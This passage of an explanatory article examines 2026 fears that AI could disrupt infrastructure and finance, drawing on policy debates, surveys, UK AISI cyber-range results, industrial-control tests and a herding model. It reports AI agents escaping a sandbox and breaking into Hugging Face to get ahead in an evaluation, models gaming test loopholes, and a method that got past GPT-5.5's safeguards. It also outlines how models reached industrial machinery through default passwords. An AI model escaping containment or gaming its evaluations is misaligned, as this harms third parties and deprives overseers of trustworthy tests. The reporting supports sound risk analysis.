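# Public and political fear that AI systems will disrupt infrastructure and financial markets

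## What people fear and how the subject arose

During 2026, fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could disrupt power, transport, communications, banking or financial markets spread from specialists to the wider public, and from there into election campaigns and government orders, mostly in the United States. By November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had released proposals that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of an AI system, a power popularly called a "kill switch" (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had also published its half-yearly survey of people in finance, in which 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May (Schroeder 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). In the Bank of England's survey for the first half of 2026,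 a growing number of respondents called AI risks hard to manage, but geopolitics and cyberattack remained the two main sources of worry (Radmore, *BoE publishes systemic risk survey results*).

People use "AI risk" to describe at least four separate fears: that an AI system will act on its own, that people will use AI to attack, that ordinary software on which many depend will fail, and that the boom in AI investment will end in a crash. These fears call for different remedies. For example, the power to shut down an AI model would not help a bank that has lent too much to data centre builders.

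### The basic terms

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or computer code and producing images. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the leading developers.

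An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. If someone asks how to fix a website, a chatbot replies with advice, but an agent can open the site's files, change them, test the result and try again, often with nobody approving each step. Worries about AI can extend to infrastructure because an agent with an internet connection can reach other people's computers. Developers therefore test risky agents in a "sandbox", a restricted environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside.

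Loss of control here means an AI system acting outside what its developer or user authorised, in a way they cannot promptly stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Newsom uses the phrase far more loosely in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), where he asks for advice on making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including ones that had already happened. Journalists tend to write that an agent has "gone rogue", which Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains as acting beyond the task it was given, a definition that covers both deleting the wrong folder and seizing a power grid.

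Critical infrastructure means the power, water, transport, communications, health care and payment systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Financial stability is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through a shock.

### Four fears that share one vocabulary

In the extreme version of this fear, which ABC News described in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), an AI system acting on its own escapes human oversight, takes over vital infrastructure and kills millions of people or everyone. These forecasts usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI becomes good at training better AI, each round speeds up the next, and the resulting system can get past any protection that people have built. Analysts disagreed sharply about how likely this is. Peter Slattery of MIT gave it some credence but thought it very uncertain whether the feedback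 loop would work. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the scenario received more media attention than its likelihood warranted.

The real cases are much smaller than the ones people fear. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find information that would help them in the evaluation they were taking. *Are we losing control of AI?*, in The Straits Times, distinguishes between two possibilities. An AI system may cause harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, because the instruction left out something the person took for granted, or it may develop a goal of its own that conflicts with what people want. On OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face break-in looks like the first kind, which is less like science fiction but not obviously reassuring. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and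 Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

One fear is that people will use AI as a tool for attacks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, as Veiga recounts. In November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source agent platform, to automate break-ins at organisations in finance, energy, health care and telecommunications, among other sectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

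The fear of criminals using AI and the fear of AI acting alone are getting harder to tell apart from the outside. Google's security researchers described attackers whose AI tools scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack on it without human involvement. The victim sees a machine breaking in whether or not a person wanted the attack, but the remedy depends on that difference. Making an AI system faithfully do what its user asks addresses the problem of AI acting alone, but it also makes the system useful to criminals.

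Large computer systems can break without an attacker or AI. In January 2023, an outage in a single government system delayed or cancelled thousands of flights across the United States, as AP reported in *Air travel across US thrown into chaos after computer outage*. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that added complexity brings added vulnerability, and gave the example that he couldn't get the refrigerator he wanted in a version without Wi-Fi.

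When a run of outages hit air traffic control, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and others in November 2026, officials and companies mostly blamed faulty updates, bugs and configuration errors, but many of the people affected first thought of other explanations. CityNews reported in *Could everything be broken?* (2026) that Maxine Gustafson, a physician assistant stranded in Chicago, wondered whether it was a cyberattack, and that a traveller at Newark airport thought of wars fought by shutting down airspace or a power grid.

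Senator Mark Warner of Virginia argued that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies must patch many systems at once, and that the rush strains systems that were never built for it. Cybersecurity specialists made much the same argument in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). If they are right, AI can help cause an outage even when no AI system has misbehaved and nobody has attacked anything. People who blamed AI for the outages would then be partly correct, but for a reason they may well not have considered.

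Some people fear that over-investment in AI will cause a financial crash. Technology companies have spent and borrowed heavily to build data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, expecting future revenue. If that revenue disappointed, share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay and the losses would spread to lenders and investors. The Federal Reserve has compared the boom with the telecommunications investment of the late 1990s. Such a crash could happen without AI being dangerous, if it proved less useful than investors hoped.

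The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff considers a stock market fall of 30% or more entirely plausible and thinks it could easily lead to a recession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026). When professional investors speak of AI risk, they often mean only a market fall like this. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 34% named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23% a month before, as the Russian business newspaper Kommersant reported in *Долги растут не по уму*.

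### Why an answer or a speech often does not show which fear is meant

The Federal Reserve's 87% figure illustrates the difficulty. Schroeder reports that respondents had in mind cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI, and the chance that an AI earnings slowdown would pull down the whole market. The figure therefore covers at least two of the four fears. The survey also recorded cyberattacks (named by 43% of respondents) and a fall in risky assets (52%) as separate concerns, so a banker worried about an AI-assisted attack on payment systems could be counted twice. The sample was also small. Mint, in *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), reports 23 respondents, so 87% represents 20 people.

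Polls are more informative when they name who would do the harm. *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (Semafor, 2025) describes a poll published in October 2025 by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Nearly nine in ten US adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country within 20 years. These respondents plainly feared people attacking with AI, but the result doesn't show whether they pictured a blackout, a stolen database or a flood of false news.

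Politicians have less reason than pollsters to be precise. Newsom justified his September order by citing, in a single clause, people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI and AI agents that had hacked companies. The order did not mention the power grid or any other utility. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), nevertheless described the order in the context of growing public alarm about harms "such as AI creating a bioweapon or bringing down the power grid". That wording leaves open whether a person told the AI to do it.

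By 18 November Newsom's office was more specific. Its announcement, which Random Lengths News carried as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), cited dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments. It also cited the prospect of AI designing its own successors. But when reporters asked Newsom that same week, with the outages in the news, whether AI was going rogue, he replied that President Donald Trump had been a disaster for trust in AI, an answer that a worried listener could take as a yes.

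People sometimes discuss these fears together. Keith reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (2026) that a panel in Washington on 1 December, titled "What Do We Have to Fear? AI and Catastrophic Risk", discussed both AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and the possibility of artificial superintelligence. There are reasonable grounds for this, since both fears concern the same models and some of the same defences would help.

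Public alarm about runaway AI could also disrupt financial markets, whether or not the alarm is justified. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump privately worried in the autumn that public hysteria over AI could jolt a stock market concentrated in AI companies.

### The separate grievance about data centres

Much of the opposition to data centres comes from local concerns, though it is often counted as fear of AI. People who live near a planned site object to higher electricity bills and to the land and water it would use. They may have no opinion on whether an AI system could escape its developer. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) argues that the backlash has less to do with abstract fears than with electric bills. That is one newsletter's judgement, but it fits the complaints residents make.

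In September 2026, Trump treated the voter backlash against data centres and the rise in concern about frontier models as one issue, blaming both on a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Straits Times. His opponents are tempted to do the same, because an angry meeting about a substation is easy to present as a popular demand for AI safety law. The backlash does overlap with the fear about investment, because after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, some investors expected closer scrutiny of AI infrastructure, which could slow construction and the revenue that is supposed to pay for it, as Kommersant reported.

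### From Turing to the start of 2026

The idea that machines might take control is about as old as the computer, but two early predictions of it had little to do with power stations or banks. The British mathematician Alan Turing made one in 1951. Less than a decade later, Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

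Worry about computers and infrastructure had more ordinary causes. In the late 1990s it centred on the "millennium bug", the risk that programs storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent years repairing these programs. The grounding of flights in January 2023 was a similar case. Both times the danger was old or badly maintained software, and nobody thought the software had goals of its own.

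AI risk became a subject of public statements in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, called on developers to pause training more powerful systems for six months, but they did not. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, told the US Senate that more capable systems could help people carry out attacks.

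In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England. Their declaration listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI, and they commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The declaration did not list a stock market crash or ordinary software failure, and the report's 2026 edition has no chapter on an investment bust. In that edition, "systemic risks" are effects on jobs and human autonomy, which is quite different from what a central banker would mean by the phrase.

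California then addressed part of this fear in law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a kill switch, but in 2025 he signed a milder one, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". According to CalMatters' summary, an incident counts if it kills at least 50 people, involves chemical or biological weapons, or causes more than $1 billion in losses from theft or damage. A long blackout or a very large bank theft could presumably qualify on financial losses alone.

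Concern about AI in finance developed separately. In November 2025, 30% of the Federal Reserve's market contacts named AI as a possible shock over the following 12 to 18 months, mainly out of concern that enthusiasm for AI had driven up share prices and might reverse, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), a summary from Wisconsin's institute of accountants. The Federal Reserve listed cyberattacks, an older concern, separately. It still did so in spring 2026, when its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* noted that more respondents were naming AI than in the autumn.

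At the start of 2026, investors were worried about prices, and AI researchers were worried about misuse and loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. They were cautious about loss of control, a risk they described as "unusually ambiguous" in a passage quoted by Veiga, with current systems showing early signs of some relevant abilities but not at levels that could enable it. Five months before the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, they also warned that safety testing before release was becoming less reliable because models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests.

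## How an AI system could disrupt power, water, transport or communications

To cut off a town's water by hacking, an attacker has to reach the utility's network, find a weakness in it, get from the office computers to the ones that run the pumps, and then stop the pumps or make them do something harmful. Hospitals and businesses that depend on the water then start to fail. The sequence is the same whether a criminal directs an AI system or the system acts on its own. AI helps much more with some stages than others, and researchers have tested the early stages far more thoroughly than the later ones.

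### Getting in and finding weaknesses

An attacker usually gets in through a computer that faces the internet, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong message. AI lets one attacker try all of these on many organisations at once, at little cost. The main defence is to reduce what attackers can target. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence against hacking, told them to remove internet access from any system that doesn't need it and to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Dealing with flaws that quickly is hard for a utility, because it can't always restart a control system to install an update.

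Once inside, the attacker needs a flaw to exploit, and AI has greatly reduced the skill this takes. In an earlier study by RAND, a US research organisation, people using AI chatbots from August 2025 had eight hours to solve a set of hacking exercises, and they almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs, solved each of the same exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person only had to step in when a process hung.

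The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the same progress by the length of hacking task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and that two models that followed in the spring exceeded that trend too. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models solved nearly all the long ones, so these tasks can barely measure them any more.

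Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. When AISI ran several of them against a copy of its own systems, every model found at least one flaw worth patching.

### The UK's simulated attacks on company networks

These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that starts with exploring the network and ends with complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't measure how often an AI system would manage to break in.

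AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first complete solution, which an Anthropic model achieved in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within weeks. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded twice as often, so a model can become noticeably more dangerous without a new name or a public launch.

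AISI then built a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Despite its name, it has nothing to do with power plants. AISI spent five months on it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and deliberately built in no route for an attacker. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

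Two OpenAI models found routes anyway. The table gives results for all the ranges, including Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | AISI |
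| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later report | Axios; AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Diario TI |
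| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Diario TI |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

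The result has large caveats, most of which AISI noted itself. It ran the models without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public versions. It also turned off a built-in Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems directly, though without passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur rightly stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside one.

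I would not lean too heavily on the missing safeguards, though.

 

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a single method that got past every cyber safeguard on GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its protections. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more lasting problem because users can remove their safeguards. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already compromise some British company networks unaided.

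### What a test without defenders cannot show

The Last Ones range has no security staff, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model attacking it doesn't need to avoid detection. Zero Energy has automated protection, but nobody watches the alerts. In a real company, someone might notice the intrusion, disconnect the machine and change the passwords, and the attacker would have to start again. These tests therefore can't show whether an AI system would finish its attack before somebody stopped it, or whether it could avoid detection.

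The evidence on whether AI systems can attack without being detected is mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. From Sol to Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. However, when AISI ran AI agents against the copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks defenders could detect attacks like the one on Zero Energy, but that detection only helps if they react in time.

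An AI attacker could be tested more realistically in an exercise like Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise. The SANS Institute, a training body, prepared a working power generation system for it, with close to 70 physical control devices. Sixteen teams had to keep the power on while human attackers tried to disrupt it, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Such a test would show much more about the grid than having the AI break into another simulated network with no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but note that these cost far more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

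### From office computers to machinery

Operational technology (OT) is the engineering term for the computers that run turbines, pumps and switches. Utilities try to separate these computers from the office network with firewalls and intermediate zones, so that someone who steals an accountant's password can't open a valve.

Cooling Tower, a seven-step cyber range, was AISI's attempt to test this crossing from office systems to industrial ones. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both failed it, but they got stuck on the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial part, so their failure was weak evidence that AI is bad at attacking machinery. The newer Mythos Preview then completed the whole range in three of ten attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower was a small simulation without defenders.

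Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence and technology contractor, tested AI models on real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices from several manufacturers, separate network zones and a robotic arm. The company gave two frontier models, which it has not named, the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no technical documents. The models achieved all eight attack goals the company had set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took over the robotic arm and moved it.

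The most worrying run for a utility involved the software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. A model first changed the wrong version of the operators' display, then corrected its mistake when the change had no effect. It also found that the system had open connections to 14 industrial devices. An attacker with that access could send commands to the machinery while the control room screens showed something else.

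InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) explains that the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a flaw or doing anything with a physical effect. The test therefore shows that the models could do the technical work, but it didn't test AI acting alone. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but the use of real equipment makes the findings harder to dismiss.

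Firewalls and separated zones delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a motor set to local control would not start remotely. But the models often got around these obstacles. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, which many industrial devices accept without checking who sent them. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but according to Help Net Security, this work used to take several specialists and days of effort.

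### Causing a failure that lasts

An AI system that got a command through to one machine would still need to do more to cause a blackout. Plants differ in their equipment and layout, and many have safety devices that activate when something goes wrong. Staff can also run some equipment by hand, if there are still enough people on site who know how.

The need to study each plant in detail has long been a good protection against attackers. Frenos, an industrial security company, tested how well AI can plan attacks. It gave ten models information about water, power and other industrial systems and ran almost 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. The three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model did so 36% of the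 time.

The three models behind the 90% figure achieved full success in only 18% to 32% of attempts, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* reported. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos stressed that it had not shown that AI could pick a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

An incompetent attack can still do damage. Industrial control systems are sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, and Yeniçağ notes that even a failed attempt can halt operations. This is relevant to the fear of AI acting on its own, because an agent that entered a water company's network while pursuing an unrelated goal might stop the pumps by accident.

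Transport and communications services often depend on fairly ordinary computers, which hold an airline's bookings, a railway's timetable or a phone company's customer records, while a power station's output depends on physical machinery. An attacker may therefore be able to stop these services without crossing into OT. The US flight outage of January 2023 did not require any machinery to fail. AISI's company-network results are more directly relevant to such services than to a turbine.

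### How one failure reaches other systems

Water pumps, phone masts, hospitals and payment terminals all need electricity, so a power cut can disrupt them all. A fire at one substation closed Heathrow Airport in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and energy security* (Baxter, 2025) cites estimates that a 24-hour blackout across the UK could cost billions of pounds, and that one lasting more than a few days could cost tens of billions, cause supply chains to fail, and strain hospitals and emergency services. The article is an advertorial for an engineering institution and doesn't give a source for the estimates, so they are only a rough guide.

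AI changes this stage least, because once the power is off, the damage depends mostly on how long it stays off and how well everyone else has prepared. A hospital's generator works the same whether a storm or a hacker caused the outage, until the fuel runs out. AI might make things worse by letting an attacker hit several services together, or by feeding operators false information while they try to restore supply, which Baxter also raises. The NCSC advises being able to isolate and recover damaged systems while keeping critical services going, which helps whatever caused the failure.

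### What national security professionals expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked national security professionals how they thought AI would affect this contest between attackers and defenders (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). IST sent 350 invitations, first through its professional networks and then to people whom respondents suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, and IST offered each $150. All were based in the United States, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

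The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that called for a pause in AI training in 2023. IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. Self-selection is probably the bigger problem, since people who already think AI is an important policy issue are more likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes on a survey about it. The report acknowledges this. The survey also closed before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect the alarm that followed.

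In *AI and the Future of National Security*, 57% of respondents expected AI to tilt the cybersecurity balance towards attackers in the near term, and 81% thought all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's online summary. These answers are compatible because both sides can improve while attackers benefit sooner. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a utility has to find the flaws in its own systems, test the repairs and install them without interrupting supply.

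The percentages probably come from a small group, because the cybersecurity questions were optional and only for people with relevant expertise. About 18 participants (16%) named cybersecurity, including infrastructure protection, as a main area of expertise.

Respondents worried most about the speed of attacks (70%) and the lower barrier to entry (68%). In their written answers, most expected AI to produce faster and more numerous attacks on poorly defended infrastructure rather than wholly new kinds of attack. The behavior of Booz Allen's models was largely consistent with these expectations.

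Respondents were less sure about AI acting alone. Asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation, and nobody was highly confident. In the main survey, the median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. IST's online summary misstates this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. When respondents ranked threats to US national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding control to AI.

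### Could an AI system bring down a grid by itself?

No one has tested an AI attack on a working power grid, so experts have to extrapolate from laboratory results, and they do so in very different ways.

Such disruption seems possible because most of the technical stages have now worked at least once. The Astra models took over a hardened network without human help, and Booz Allen's models reached industrial equipment and moved it. Neither result required a plant's technical documents. Attempts are also cheap, since a thousand runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at $168 each, would cost less than $200,000, and an AI system can work on many targets at once. AISI regards its results as the least these models can do, and its past predictions have been too cautious. OpenAI now places both Astra models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at this level as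 one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Sceptics can reply that these stages have worked separately, under favourable conditions, and that disrupting a grid would take more than breaking into one network. A grid has many power stations and substations, often with different owners and equipment, and operators keep spare capacity so that losing one station doesn't black out the rest. An attacker would have to succeed at many sites at about the same time, before the first victims warned the others, and then stop engineers from restoring power by hand. The laboratory evidence that AI can defeat strong defences is also limited. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, and Haigh warned against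 treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Part of this disagreement is over what "hardened" means. Zero Energy was hardened compared with AISI's earlier ranges, but it had no security team. Irregular's fully hardened targets may have been considerably tougher, in which case both results can be right.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics on the risk of a national blackout. Their case is much weaker for a single small utility with old equipment, default passwords and nobody watching the network at night. Models have already overcome most of the obstacles to disrupting such a utility in tests, and 16 minutes leaves little time to wake someone who could respond. The danger to a whole region depends largely on how well an AI system can repeat its success across different sites while people are trying to stop it, which none of these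 tests measured.

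## How AI could destabilise financial markets, and what financial authorities ask for

Loss of confidence can do more damage to a bank than to a water company, which can keep supplying water as long as its pumps work. A bank lends out most of the money its depositors could ask for at any moment, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them ask at once. Markets are similarly vulnerable, because a share is worth only what someone will pay for it today. Losses can therefore spread far beyond the fault or news that started them.

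AI could destabilise financial markets in four ways. Attackers could use it to disable a payment system, an exchange or a large bank. Trading systems built on similar AI models could all sell at the same moment. Banks could come to rely on so few AI and cloud suppliers that one supplier's failure would stop many banks from operating. The prices of AI companies' shares and debt could also fall sharply. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed most of these risks in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech he gave in Milan on 16 November 2026.

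### Cyberattacks on payments, exchanges and banks

Large banks send one another payments all day, and each relies on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If an attacker stops one bank from sending payments but not from receiving them, money piles up there, the other banks run short, and the cautious ones hold back their own payments until they know what has happened.

The economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modelled how a cyberattack could spread through the main US payment network in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, first published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2020. They estimated that disabling any one of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the network on average. When they assumed the other banks would react by hoarding cash, the estimated damage was far larger.

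A real attack in November 2023 followed part of this sequence. Criminals locked the computers of the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and the firm could no longer settle some trades in US government bonds in the normal way. For a time it owed $9 billion to BNY, the bank that handled settlement. Its parent put in money to cover the debt and the bond market kept working, but the broker was fairly small and its parent was very rich.

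The damage from an attack depends heavily on how long it lasts. Banks can catch up on a few lost hours before the end of the day. But if an attack changes account balances instead of blocking access to them, a bank has to find the last correct copy of its records before it can safely reopen, and its customers may panic in the meantime.

AI mainly affects the start of this sequence, by making it easier to find a way into a system. In its spring report, the Federal Reserve already treated cyberattacks as one of three near-term risks to the financial system. In its November report, according to Mint, it said AI tools might make it easier to carry out sophisticated attacks on payment systems and trading platforms. Barr added that AI agents might exploit such weaknesses without anyone telling them to, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

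He also said that as customers start to let AI agents act for them, a bank may be unable to confirm that an agent trying to move money has the customer's permission. The bank then risks locking out its own customers if it blocks too many agents and letting thieves in if it blocks too few.

It is hard to judge how much of the evidence from AISI's simulated attacks applies to finance, because none of the networks described above imitated a payment system or had the round-the-clock security staff that a large bank employs. Smaller banks and their software suppliers are probably easier targets.

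### Many trading systems reacting alike

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, long before the current AI models existed, automated selling caused US share prices to plunge within minutes. Prices recovered almost as quickly, and the event is now known as the flash crash. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

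At 2.32 pm, with the market already falling, a large investor started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster, although few people wanted to own the contracts. The price of the contracts fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and the price began to recover.

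The panic had meanwhile spread to ordinary shares. Many automated traders withdrew, leaving some sell orders to be filled by placeholder bids at absurdly low prices. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny. The exchanges cancelled these trades. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to "spoofing" (placing orders he meant to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand), including on that day. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

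The trading programs of 2010 followed simple rules and differed from firm to firm. Barr worried that traders might come to rely on a small set of similar AI models trained on similar data. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes him on two ways this could go wrong. The models could share a flaw, or someone could deceive them all at once with false news or misleading orders.

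#### A calculation of herding

A simple model shows how much similarity matters. Suppose N traders each place one order, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. The orders average zero, each has a standard deviation of s (a measure of its typical size), and any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Adding the orders together gives the net order flow, the imbalance that pushes the price up or down. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

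N s² (1 + (N − 1) r).

The formula adds up N individual variances of s² each and N(N − 1) covariances of r s² each.

When the orders of 100 traders are unrelated, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the standard deviation of net order flow is 10 times that of one trader's orders. With a correlation of 0.3 between traders, it is about 55 times. If the price moves in proportion to net order flow, its typical swing becomes about five and a half times as large, although no trader is placing bigger orders.

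A correlation of 0.3 can arise when a shared influence, such as a common AI model's analysis of the news, accounts for 30% of the variance of each order and the trader's own reasons account for the rest. When the 100 orders are added up, the shared influence accounts for about 98% of the variance of the total, because the traders' individual reasons largely cancel out. The effect grows with the number of traders. With 10,000 of them, the imbalance at a correlation of 0.3 is about 55 times what it would be if their orders were unrelated.

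The model leaves out several things that can make a crash worse. Its traders act once and never react to the price, whereas in 2010 selling led to more selling. The correlation stays fixed, but in a real panic it would probably rise. No one trades with borrowed money, so no one is forced to sell. Other simplifications make the model too severe. It has no bargain hunters or dealers who step in when prices fall too far, and it treats all correlated trading as a disturbance. If a company really has lost half its value, traders ought to sell its shares together, and doing so makes the price more accurate.

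The 0.3 is also assumed rather than measured. Human fund managers already read the same newspapers and copy one another, so AI makes markets less stable only if it makes traders more alike.

#### Experiments on herding and collusion

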